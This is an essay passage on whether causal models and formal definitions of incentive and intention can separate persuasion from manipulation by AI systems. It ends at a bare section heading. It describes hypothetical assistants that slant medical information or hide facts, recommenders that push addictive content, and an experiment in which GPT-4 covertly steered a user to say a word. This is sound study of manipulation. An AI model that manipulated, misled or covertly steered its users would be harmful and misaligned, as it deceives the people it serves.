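# Whether causal structure can separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation

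## The question and the causal models used to ask it

An AI system that advises people changes what they believe or want, and so may change how they act. It may give someone a new fact, argue for a conclusion, ask a question that makes them reconsider what they want, or play on a fear. Influence that works by giving a person evidence or arguments they can assess is usually called rational persuasion. Manipulation is a disputed category of influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that most people find objectionable. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead uses "persuasion" for every attempt to change belief or behaviour, and treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence.

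Some researchers have tried to state the question more precisely with causal models, which are diagrams and equations that describe what affects what in a situation. *Causality*, an introduction by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues for the Causal Incentives Working Group, even claims that nobody can grasp manipulation, intent, harm or fairness without a causal model of the world. Such models are good at showing when an AI agent has a reason to change the mind of its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. It is much less clear whether a test stated in these models can also tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, or whether that requires something else, such as an account of good reasoning or consent.

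### A patient and her assistant

Suppose a patient has to decide whether to have an operation. In this invented example, surviving the operation is worth 100 to her, dying is worth 0, and life without the operation is worth 80. Her true chance of survival is 90%, so the operation is worth 90 to her on average, ten more than declining. She does not know the true chance, and accepts if she believes it is above 80%, since at 80% the two options are worth the same to her.

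Before she decides, her AI assistant can do one of three things. It can stay silent, which leaves her original estimate unchanged. It can give her the figures both ways (nine in ten patients survive, one in ten dies) and name the study they come from. Or it can send a slanted message, with a lot about recoveries and nothing about deaths.

| Assistant's message | Her estimate of survival | Her choice | Worth to her |
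|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 75% | declines | 80 |
| Figures both ways, with source | 88% | accepts | 90 |
| Slanted message | 97% | accepts | 90 |

This question arises in medicine, where philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon manipulates a patient if he tells her that an operation has a 90% survival rate, rather than a 10% fatality rate, to steer her towards the choice he thinks best. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) cites evidence that patients choose an operation more often when they hear the survival figure. The surgeon cannot avoid the problem by giving both figures, since he has to mention one first.

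### Why an agent on her side still acts on her mind

Agents with the wrong goals are an obvious source of manipulation, though perhaps not the only one. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Its designers worry that it will show polarising content because users with stronger opinions click more predictably. The conflict between this reward and what the user wants seems to explain the manipulation.

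Now suppose the patient's assistant has exactly her utility function, so that it does well only when she does. It scores 80 if she declines and 90 if she accepts. It cannot make the operation safer and can affect how well she does only by changing her estimate of the risk, so its best policy is to raise her estimate of the chance that the operation is safe above 80%. The honest figures and the slanted message both get her to accept and both score 90, so sharing her goals gives the assistant no reason to prefer the honest figures.

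The example is contrived to give a neat result, but the phenomenon is more general. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which a human and an AI assistant share one reward function, which the human knows and the assistant has to learn. It shows that an assistant playing optimally sometimes hides information that it could have shown the human without giving up anything else. In one example, she looks at a list of available versions of a software package. Only some will work with the rest of her system, and the assistant knows which ones but she does not. The assistant can only remove versions from the list before she sees it, and its best policy is to remove the ones that will not work.

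In that case the assistant hides things only because it cannot talk. Emmons and colleagues prove that a free and unlimited channel to the human removes the need to hide anything, though they doubt that real messages are ever free or always understood. Another of their examples does not depend on the assistant being unable to talk. The human chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. She tends to err, and errs more when the options are close in value. The assistant can show her a full manual page with the exact values, or a short summary that names the better setting but not how much better it is. With the error rate the paper uses, she averages about 3.93 with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual, so she does slightly better with less information.

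These theorems and toy cases concern idealised players, so they show that the incentive can exist but give little evidence of how often a deployed assistant would act on it. Emmons and colleagues also avoid calling their assistants' behaviour "deception", because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated, though less certain, beliefs. Still, their results show that one cannot certify an agent's influence as harmless just by checking that the agent wants for the principal what she wants for herself.

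### Diagrams, functions and hypotheticals

Influence diagrams began as an aid for people making decisions. Everitt and colleagues instead used them to predict what a system will do once trained to pursue an objective. The approach draws on Judea Pearl's work on causation, which Koller and Milch were the first to combine with game theory, according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026). *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) calls the diagrams a "common toolkit" for analysing the incentives of AI systems.

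A causal influence diagram is a directed graph without loops. Its nodes are variables, and they come in three kinds. Decision nodes are what the agent chooses, utility nodes are what it is trying to maximise, and every other relevant feature of the situation is a structure node (some authors prefer "chance node"). Nothing leads out of a utility node. The patient's case has one decision, the message $M$. Her belief $B$ and her choice $C$ are structure nodes, and the utility $U$ is how well things go for her:

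$$M \rightarrow B \rightarrow C \rightarrow U$$

An arrow stands for direct causal influence, so leaving one out means assuming there is no such influence. Here, the missing arrow from $M$ directly to $C$ represents the assumption that the message affects her choice only by changing her estimate. If the message could also shame her into agreeing without changing her estimate, the diagram would need that arrow. Arrows into a decision node instead show what the agent knows when it chooses, a convention also used in more recent work such as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). For example, if an assistant looked up the survival rate before writing, an arrow would run from the rate to the message.

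The diagram doesn't show how strong an influence is or whether it is positive or negative. The structural functions specify this. Each node other than the decision has one, which determines the node's value from the values of its parents. The table above amounts to a set of structural functions. The rule for $B$ returns 75, 88 or 97 depending on the message, the rule for $C$ returns "accept" whenever $B$ exceeds 80, and the rule for $U$ returns 90 for acceptance and 80 for refusal. Each function may also take a background variable as input, such as her family history or her mood that morning, and all the randomness in the model comes from these variables. The decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy, and an optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

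With the functions in hand one can define two kinds of hypothetical.

An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(X=x)$, replaces the rule for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other rule unchanged. Under $\mathrm{do}(B=75)$ the patient declines and gets 80, whatever the assistant has written to her. Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates this with a clinic where physicians reserve the better of two treatments for the oldest fifth of their patients, none of whom would recover on either. If giving every patient the better treatment rather than the worse would raise the clinic's overall recovery rate by ten points, then in this model the records show nobody recovering on the better treatment and 37.5% recovering on the worse. Intervening to give every patient the same treatment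 yields recovery rates of 40% for the better and 30% for the worse. A study that compared patients who received slanted messages with patients who did not could go wrong in the same way if assistants tended to slant their messages to frightened patients.

A counterfactual concerns what a variable would have been had events gone differently. $B_{\text{silence}}$, the belief the patient would have held had the assistant stayed silent, is 75%, even though she did read the figures and now believes 88%. Unlike an intervention, a counterfactual takes into account what the actual events reveal about the background conditions. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a gardener's sprinkler runs exactly when it is not raining, it rains on 30% of days, and the grass turns green only if it gets water from one source or the other. If the sprinkler is switched off on an arbitrary day, the grass has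 a 30% chance of being green. But if the sprinkler was in fact running that day and the grass was green, it cannot have been raining, so without the sprinkler the grass would certainly not have been green. Complaints about influence tend to be counterfactual, since they concern what this particular patient, who did accept, would have done if her assistant had written something else.

Counterfactuals can also be nested. $U_{B_{\text{slanted}}}$ is how well the patient would do if the assistant stayed silent but she held the belief the slanted message would have produced. In a simple chain, this equals the 90 she gets from the slanted message itself, because the message affects her only through her belief. If reading it also gave her a sleepless night, the two quantities would differ, and the nested one would isolate the effect that runs through her belief. Everitt and colleagues use nested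 counterfactuals to define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has when changing some variable is a means to increasing its own utility.

Drawing the patient's choice as a structure node is open to question, because it treats her as a mechanism with a fixed rule for converting messages into beliefs. She could instead have her own decision and utility nodes, in what Hammond and colleagues call a causal game. A patient who knew that her assistant always slants its messages would discount them, and the 97% would no longer follow.

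### What a test could read

A causal model has two parts on which a test for manipulation could base its verdict. One is the graph, which consists of the nodes and the arrows between them. A test that uses only the graph is attractive because it needs very little information. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, for example, Ward, Everitt and colleagues infer from the graph alone that a recommender trained on user feedback may have an incentive to influence the user's preferences. But the three messages in the patient's case are three values of a single node, and the arrows are the same whichever one the assistant sends, so a test that uses only the graph must give all three the same verdict.

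A finer graph might separate the honest message from the slanted one, but only because of how its nodes were chosen. If the patient's belief is split into "what she takes the figures to be" and "how safe she feels", the honest message might run through one node and the slanted message mostly through the other. But whoever split the belief this way already had a view about which route was legitimate. In the comments under *Causality*, a reader objected that something has to divide the world into variables before anyone can calculate a counterfactual, and the reply conceded that causality is relative to a frame which the variables define.

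The structural functions contain much more information than the graph, and many different sets of functions fit the same graph. Bareinboim and colleagues note that the graph keeps only which variables may enter each function and how the background factors relate. A test that uses the functions can therefore distinguish cases that the graph alone cannot. Suppose the operation's true survival rate were 60%. An assistant that always reports the figures would leave the patient's estimate near 60%, and she would decline. An assistant that always slants its report would leave her estimate at 97%, and she would accept an operation worth 60 to her in place of a life worth 80. The two assistants share a graph but differ in how her belief would respond if the facts were different. However, someone has to find these functions, which is very difficult for a real person's beliefs.

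Other facts are in neither place. Two observers might accept the same model of the patient, including every number, and still disagree. One thinks that stories of recovery are evidence, since those people did recover, and that a patient who feels safer after reading them is responding sensibly to what she has learned. The other thinks the assistant has worked on her feelings. They agree about what she would have believed and done under every message. They disagree about whether going from vivid stories to a survival estimate is a good way to form a belief, and no entry in the table settles that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make an influence manipulative, and notes the worry that even accurate information can manipulate through the choice of what to include. One could add a node for "formed her belief well" and write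 a function that returns yes for some routes and no for others. A test could then get the answer from the model, and might apply it more consistently than people do, but whoever wrote the function would have needed the answer beforehand.

One serious reply is that a good way of forming beliefs may simply be one that keeps them, or the choices based on them, in line with the facts. In that case, the functions already contained the norm. The patient's case is a problem for the version about choices. An assistant with her utility function could send her the slanted message when the true survival rate is 90% and stay silent when it is 60%, since she already declines if she hears nothing. No other policy would give higher utility. Her choice would then match the facts both times, but many people would still say the assistant manipulated her in the first case.

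## Why an incentive or intention to change someone's mind does not show manipulation

The instrumental control incentive of Everitt and colleagues is meant to pick out the variables that an agent can both affect and benefit from controlling. The patient's assistant would do better if it could raise her true chance of survival, but no message can do that. Its message might make her fonder of the assistant, but the assistant gains nothing from that if her fondness has no bearing on how well she does.

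### Working out the incentive

Let $U_{X_d}$ be the nested counterfactual in which the agent follows its policy as usual but a variable $X$ takes the value it would have had under decision $d$. Given what the agent observes before deciding, written $\mathbf{pa}^D$, it has an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

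The formula leaves open which $d$ it has in mind, and the natural reading is that one is enough.

The patient's assistant observes nothing before it writes, so the calculation is short. Its optimal policies are to send the figures, to send the slanted message, or to pick between them at random, and each yields a utility of 90. Suppose it sends the figures but her estimate stays at 75%, as it would have under silence. She declines, and the utility is 80. The utility is also 80 if it sends the slanted message and her estimate stays at 75%. Because holding her estimate fixed changes the utility under every optimal policy, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive over her belief. The ten-point gap corresponds to what Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the part of a decision's effect that runs through a mediator (here, her belief).

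The formula requires only that the two sides differ, so an agent can have the incentive without having anything to gain by changing the variable. In the version of the case where her true chance of survival is 60%, the assistant can do no better than leave her alone, and she then declines the operation and gets 80. If she instead held the 97% estimate that the slanted message would have produced, she would accept an operation worth only 60. The two sides differ again, so the assistant has the incentive even though it has nothing to gain by changing her belief.

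The graph alone is enough to find where such incentives could arise. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits an instrumental control incentive over $X$ exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$. In the patient's graph, her belief and her choice both lie on such a path. The path is necessary because, without it, either the decision cannot change $X$ or $X$ cannot change the utility, so giving $X$ the value it would have had under another decision makes no difference to the utility.

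The other half shows only that, for any graph with such a path, the incentive exists under some structural functions. It doesn't show that the incentive exists under the functions that actually hold. Suppose the patient had started with an estimate of 85%, and every message left her at 85% or higher. She would accept whatever the assistant sent, so the assistant would have no incentive to influence her belief, although the graph would be the same. The slanted message would be just as slanted if the assistant sent it without that incentive.

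### Two messages, one node

An incentive is a property of a variable in the causal graph, and an honest message and a slanted one are two values of the same decision node. The path criterion uses only the graph, so it cannot distinguish the two messages.

Calculating the incentive requires the structural functions and the utilities as well as the graph, but the incentive still can't separate the messages. Because it covers all optimal policies at once, it describes what the assistant stands to gain or lose through her belief, not which message the assistant sent. One could instead measure how much the assistant gains from each message through her belief, but in the patient's case the gain is ten points for both.

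So far the two messages have been worth the same to the assistant, and a slight preference for honesty would make it choose the balanced one only if their values stay very close. Suppose that the figures and their source take some effort to read, and that this lowers the patient's utility by 1 point. The balanced message is now worth 89 to her, while the slanted one is still worth 90. The slanted message is therefore the only optimal choice, even though the assistant's utility function is the same as hers. (The graph gains an arrow from the message to the utility, since the effort does not depend on what she believes, but the graph is still the same for every message.) The assistant also still has an incentive to influence her belief, because the slanted message would be worth only 80 if it left her estimate at 75%.

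A defender of shared utilities could reply that the example leaves out something the person in it cares about, since most people dislike being sent slanted messages. If receiving one lowers her utility by 3 points, the slanted message is worth 87, and an assistant with her utility function will send the figures instead. This is a fair reply, but it means that her protection depends on the details of her utility function. If she minds only when she finds out, an assistant that can count on her not finding out loses nothing by slanting the message.

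Many systems are meant to change people's minds. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more. It has an incentive to change the students' beliefs, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. Some researchers would call all intentional influence manipulative, whether or not it does harm, which avoids having to draw a line. But almost every AI system that deals with people influences them, and a student can ask to be influenced in this way. If the maths tutor counts as manipulative, the term no longer identifies something that most people find objectionable.

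This argument covers only tests that use the graph alone, together with the incentive as Everitt and colleagues define it. A test could still use finer nodes, the structural functions, or counterfactual questions, such as what the patient would have done had she known how the assistant chose its message.

### Defining intention

Intention seems more promising because it concerns why an agent acted, and people often excuse their influence on others by saying they did not mean it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) tries to define intention in causal models. It starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome.

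The paper distinguishes three kinds of intention that people confuse. An agent intends an action if it performs the action, could have done something else, and expects the action to be at least as good as every alternative. Under this definition, an assistant that maximises utility intends whichever message it sends, so this notion can't help identify manipulation. Intending to affect a variable is more informative, and intending to bring about a particular outcome is more specific still.

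One of the paper's examples shows why intending to affect a variable needs a careful definition. Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. If Louis gains only from Rufus's death, the simple test works well. He would not have planted the bomb if it made no difference to Rufus, but he would have planted it if it made no difference to Sibella, so her death is a side effect. Now suppose he gains 50 from each death. He would still plant the bomb if it made no difference to one of them, because he would gain from the other's death. The simple test then implies that he intends neither death.

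The solution is to look for a set of variables. Let $a$ be the action, $O$ the variable in question, and $\mathrm{REF}(a)$ a reference set of alternative actions with which one compares $a$. The agent intends to affect $O$ if there is a set $O'$ that includes $O$ and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[U_a] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}\big[U_{a',\,O' = O'_a}\big],$$

and if no smaller part of $O'$ satisfies it. In words, if the variables in $O'$ were going to turn out as they do under $a$ anyway, some alternative would be at least as good as $a$. For Louis, the set contains both deaths. If both people were going to die anyway, he could stay at home.

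To bring about a particular outcome intentionally, the agent must also regard that outcome as the best of those it thinks the action could produce. Under this definition, a doctor who removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer, knowing that the operation may kill him, intends to affect whether the patient lives but doesn't intend his death if he dies. Halpern concedes that the definition sounds odd when success is unlikely, since people would say that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win, not that he intends to.

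*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revises this account and applies it to machine learning systems. In one example, a recommender's goal is to get a user to watch videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. The recommender cannot cause this, but it counts as watching. Because this is the best outcome for the recommender, the older definition implies that it intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues want a definition under which it intends this only when the user is awake. They get this result by defining intention relative to particular settings, each of which fixes the values of all the background variables.

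In their definition, an agent follows policy $\pi$. It intentionally causes some outcomes if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi \mid W}\big].$$

Here $Y$ is a set of variables that includes the ones in question. The right-hand side holds the variables in $Y$ at the values they take under $\pi$, but only in the settings $W$. Both $Y$ and $W$ have to be as small as possible. When the user is asleep, holding "watching" fixed changes nothing, so $W$ excludes that setting.

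Both definitions help separate purposeful influence from side effects. Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, destroying Alice's car as well. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to burn anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will destroy it. Their definition also counts the means to an end as intended, so a robot that fetches coffee intends to get beans, and to resist being switched off, if these are steps in its plan.

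This sense of intent matches the legal category of direct intent. It leaves out indirect intent, which also covers the near-certain side effects of what someone aims at. For example, if a recommender predicts with near certainty that its videos will leave a user anxious, but gains nothing from the anxiety, it does not intend the anxiety in this sense.

### Teachers and swindlers

The patient's belief is a means, not a side effect. Silence yields only 80, but it would yield 90 if her estimate were going to be 97% anyway, because she would then accept. The assistant therefore intends to change her belief when it sends the slanted message. The same is true when it sends the figures, since silence would also yield 90 if her estimate were going to be 88% anyway.

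A teacher wants her pupils to believe that the Nile flows north, and a swindler wants his customers to believe that there is oil under a worthless field. Each could skip the talk if the listeners already held the belief, so both intend to change a belief in the same sense. Philosophers may object that the teacher intends her pupils to believe the *truth*, which is a different intention. I think this is a good objection, but a model can represent the difference only if it includes the truth about the Nile and a teacher whose utility depends on her pupils getting it right.

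Ward and colleagues give an example in which intention does not separate good influence from bad. A recommender knows whether a user prefers comedy or drama, and the user watches anything that matches this preference or is addictive. A "helpful" policy of always matching the preference and a "manipulative" policy of always showing addictive content both get the user to watch every time, so both are optimal. Ward and colleagues note that the manipulative policy intentionally causes the user to watch, since the recommender would have no reason to prefer that policy if the user were going to watch regardless. By the same reasoning, the helpful policy also intentionally causes the user to watch.

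Changing a structural function does separate the two policies. Ward and colleagues model a hypothetical user who is not tempted by addictive content and watches only what matches their preference. With this user, the helpful policy still always succeeds and the manipulative one always fails. But someone had to decide that the original user's response to addictive content was a temptation rather than another taste.

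The graph is no more help with intention than with incentives, because intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome of $X$ only if a directed path runs from its decision to its utility through $X$. They also prove that for every graph with such a path, there are some structural functions and some policy under which the agent does so.

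These definitions are hard to apply to real systems, because few have a utility function or a model of the world that anyone can inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which an agent intended an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is guaranteed in advance. They prove that this version agrees with the original definition when the agent is optimal under every intervention and departs from its default only for a strict gain.

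Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version of the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to chew the aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help. Ward and colleagues also instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana" without revealing that aim. It steered a conversation about breakfast towards a long yellow fruit, and stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted. The test detects an intention to influence the user in both cases, but only the second looks at all like manipulation.

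There are only a handful of these demonstrations, and Ward and colleagues themselves judged whether the answers differed in meaning. They also report a case that went wrong, in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. It seems more likely that GPT-4 had not recognised what the instructions were for, or that the mention of C-4 made it more cautious. Adding a sentence to a prompt to guarantee an outcome can also change much else about how the model responds.

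### How much the verdict depends on the model

Intention also depends on which alternatives we compare an action with. In one of Halpern's examples, a man chooses between two jobs that each pay $1,000, and he takes the one that will impress his girlfriend over the one that will please his parents. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money anyway.

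The same thing happens to the patient's assistant if reading the figures takes her 1 point of effort and it sends the slanted message. Compared with staying silent, it intends to change her belief, but compared with sending the figures, it intends only to spare her the effort. If her estimate were 97% either way, the figures would still score one point lower than the slanted message, whereas if reading them took no effort, the two messages would score the same. The assistant could therefore truthfully say that it slanted the message to save her effort.

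If the effort doesn't lower the assistant's utility, and each message belongs to the other's reference set, Halpern's definition has the stranger consequence that the assistant intends nothing about her belief, whichever message it sends. This is because the other message is already as good before one holds anything fixed. Taking silence as the only alternative avoids this, and so does the wording of Ward and colleagues, which requires only one suitable alternative. But the result still depends on which comparison somebody chooses.

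The choice of variables also affects what counts as intended. Halpern discusses a variant of the trolley problem in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track where hitting one man will stop it before it kills five others. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for the man dying, the person who diverts it intends the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, he intends the death. Similarly, an assistant might intend the patient to feel safe without intending her to stay ignorant of the deaths, or it might intend both, depending on whether the modeller gives her ignorance its own variable and where the arrows go. Halpern accepts that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

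### Whether manipulation needs either of them

An incentive and an intention might still be necessary for manipulation, even if they are not sufficient. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger sort existing definitions of manipulation along four axes, which are incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. It has an intent to do so if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Covertness is how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change her.

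The result on the harm axis depends on what one compares the influence with. Carroll and his co-authors discuss one proposal on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. The slanted message leaves the patient ten points better off than silence would, so by this standard it does her no harm. With silence as the alternative, the results for the two messages on the four axes are as follows.

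| Axis | Figures both ways | Slanted message |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive over her belief | yes | yes |
| Intent to change her belief | yes | yes |
| Harm | none | none |
| Covertness | low | probably high |

In this case, covertness alone makes the influence manipulative. But defining manipulation as covert influence has problems, because people can manipulate each other openly, for example by nagging or guilt-tripping.

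Carroll and his co-authors argue that manipulation does not require an incentive. In their extreme case, an untrained system with random settings could, by a fluke, behave in a maximally manipulative way. A more realistic case is a language model that learns to manipulate by imitating the manipulation in novels and web pages. The model is trained to predict text that people have already written, so no causal path runs from its output through a reader's beliefs to its objective. It therefore has no instrumental control incentive over those beliefs, but it may still learn to write manipulative text, such as an effective guilt trip.

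The dispute about intent is harder to settle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna, Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo all define manipulation as something a person does deliberately to the way someone else reasons or responds to reasons. An example in the same entry suggests why intent might matter. Passengers on a crowded subway car inevitably bump into each other. If Jones uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, he can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was bound to happen, because he did it on purpose. Similarly, a doctor has to mention either survival or death first, but it may matter whether she chose the order to steer her patient.

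There is a practical argument for including intent as well. Carroll and his co-authors imagine a system that, while trying out random actions during training, does something covert, harmful and rewarded. Without a condition about intent, this would count as manipulation, although the system did it by accident and does not do it consistently.

The philosopher Marcia Baron, by contrast, argues that a manipulator need not be aware of any intent to manipulate. According to Carroll and his co-authors, she thinks it is enough to intend some aim and be reckless about how one achieves it. Michael Klenk goes further. He holds that a manipulator is negligent, influencing someone while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons for that person to do what the manipulator wants.

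Both views fit the patient's assistant rather well. It aims to get her to accept the operation. When the two messages tie, it is not trying to mislead her, but its utility does not depend on whether the message that persuades her is fair. The formal definitions of intention capture the aim in Baron's account but leave out the recklessness. One could test for recklessness separately by checking whether the assistant would still send stories of recovery if they were unrepresentative. However, this tests which reasons its choice responds to, and the result is useful only to someone who has already decided which reasons ought to count.

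The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman who gives lavish presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this seems to be why she gives them, but she sincerely regards herself as generous. If this is manipulation, then manipulation does not require a conscious intention. The example counts less clearly against intention in the formal sense, which doesn't require awareness. If she would stop giving the presents if her relatives felt guilty without them, then she intends their guilt by the behavioural test of Ward and colleagues, whatever she believes about herself.

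The same reply can be made for algorithms. A recommender can satisfy the formal definition without forming an intention as a person does, and its designers may have had no such intention. Whether this is enough for blame or legal liability is a separate question. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American law on deceptive trading doesn't require intent either, though courts treat it as important evidence. There is little precedent for what intent would mean when the trader is an algorithm.

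### Why incentives are still worth finding

Incentives can still help predict manipulation. Carroll and his co-authors deny that an incentive is necessary or sufficient for manipulation, but they expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. They have not measured this, but there are good reasons to expect it. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so if influencing people raises it, a capable enough system will tend to find ways to influence them.

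The incentive also helps predict when this will happen. A system has little incentive to change people if its outputs barely affect them. A system that optimises over a long period has more opportunities to change people than one that optimises a single step, since a recommender cannot get a user addicted with one video. Carroll and his co-authors worry that platforms may make things worse by optimising long-term engagement, which some platforms have considered doing partly to reduce clickbait.

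An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because a system may have too little data or capacity to discover it, or may settle on another strategy that works well enough. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a path in the graph also does not show how strong the incentive is. But if the graph is right and no path runs from the agent's decision through a person's beliefs to the agent's utility, then the agent cannot have an instrumental control incentive over those beliefs, whatever the structural functions are. Designers can therefore try to remove the path without first agreeing on what manipulation is, although this would not prevent a guilt trip that the system had learned from novels.

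## What philosophers mean by manipulation

Most people would call a guilt trip manipulation, whether it comes from a relative or a language model. Most philosophers agree, but they disagree about why. A guilt trip is usually easy to notice, need not contain a lie, and gives its target something to think about. Subliminal advertising, flattery and nagging look quite different from it and from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sorts most theories into three rough groups, according to which a manipulator bypasses the target's reason, tricks her, or pressures her. Other philosophers look for something these tactics share, and a few doubt that manipulation can be defined.

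The surgeon who quotes the survival rate instead of the death rate is a good test case for these theories. His choice of words is a nudge, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's term for a subtle, non-coercive influence used on purpose to get people to choose better. A cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level is nudging too. These cases are hard because the nudger means well, says nothing false and leaves every option open.

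### Getting around someone's reason

Lawrence Stern described manipulation as bypassing or subverting someone's rational or moral capacities, and Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, considers this the most popular view. Subliminal advertising, as people usually imagine it, is the best example of bypassing. If a "Drink Coke" message that nobody consciously saw could make people buy a Coke, it would change their behavior without involving their deliberation. The real effect is probably tiny. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites Trappey and Woodside, who analyzed multiple studies and found that subliminal stimuli had a minimal and statistically insignificant influence.

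A guilt trip can work through its target's reasoning. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill imagines that Janice has booked a trip to Brazil and that her father, Mike, thinks she should save the money. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice has still weighed her parents' fear against her holiday, and if they really would be that frightened, this would be a reason to stay. If manipulation had to bypass reasoning, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, this guilt trip would not count, and neither would nearly any other everyday tactic.

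A looser definition would cover any non-rational influence on how someone decides. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The looser definition would include guilt trips. It would also include the surgeon's choice of words, because the two sentences contain the same information but lead to different choices.

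But many innocent things count too. People smile at a clerk to get better service, dress up for a job interview, or show graphic pictures to a smoker who already knows the risks. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) adds the example of testimony. We often accept what a credible person tells us without consciously deliberating, and this does not mean that she has manipulated us. This matters for AI assistants because much of what they do is tell people things that those people will not check.

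Cohen thinks the problem lies in language itself. "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a taunt, and the speaker's tone determines which. Listeners do not assess a tone the way they assess an argument. If every influence that worked this way were manipulative, all speech would be manipulative.

A defender could say that emotions are sometimes rational. Fear is an appropriate response to the dangers of smoking, so a frightening picture may help the smoker respond to a reason she already has. This seems right, but the defender now has to say which appeals to emotion are appropriate, which is very close to the question the definition had to answer.

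### Hidden influence

Another way to keep the link with reasoning is to say that manipulation escapes the target's notice, so that she never gets to consider whether to resist it. The political theorist Alan Ware proposed a version of this in 1981. As Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, sets it out, A manipulates B on four conditions:

1. A changes B's tastes or values, the goods B chooses, or B's reasons for choosing them.
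2. A restricts or structures B's alternatives so that B is more likely to choose as A wishes.
3. B does not know about, or does not understand, how A affects the choice.
4. People would normally hold someone in A's position responsible for the results.

In Alan Strudler's version, influence is manipulative if it works *only because* the target is unaware of the chain of events behind it. He doesn't claim that this covers every case of manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave the idea its best-known form in 2019. For them "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that the target isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of.

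These accounts fit misdirection, gaslighting and most tricks that exploit cognitive biases. They also seem to fit the surgeon, whose patient hears every word but probably doesn't notice that the wording is influencing her. Whether they do depends on what has to be hidden, though, and Klenk points out that the definition leaves this open. It might be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or how someone produced the message. The patient may know that her surgeon favours the operation but not that survival figures are more persuasive than death rates. On Strudler's version, it also matters whether she would have agreed to the operation anyway if she had known about this effect.

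The main problem with the view that manipulation must be hidden is that people nag, guilt-trip and pressure their peers openly. Gregory Whitfield and Radim Belohrad have tried to save the view by making the manipulator's intentions the hidden part. Whitfield requires only that the manipulator could plausibly deny them. But a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. It is hard to see what he could deny, or why his nagging would become acceptable if he could deny nothing.

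Klenk gives the example of websites that make a subscription so tiresome to cancel that people give up, even though they usually know what the company is doing. He also objects on moral grounds to the hidden-influence view. If influence stops being manipulation once it is out in the open, the natural remedy is to train potential victims to spot it, which shifts the burden away from the manipulators.

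Barnhill's diagnosis seems the most plausible. Manipulators favour covert methods because people resist less when they do not realise what is happening, but covertness does not define manipulation.

### Trickery

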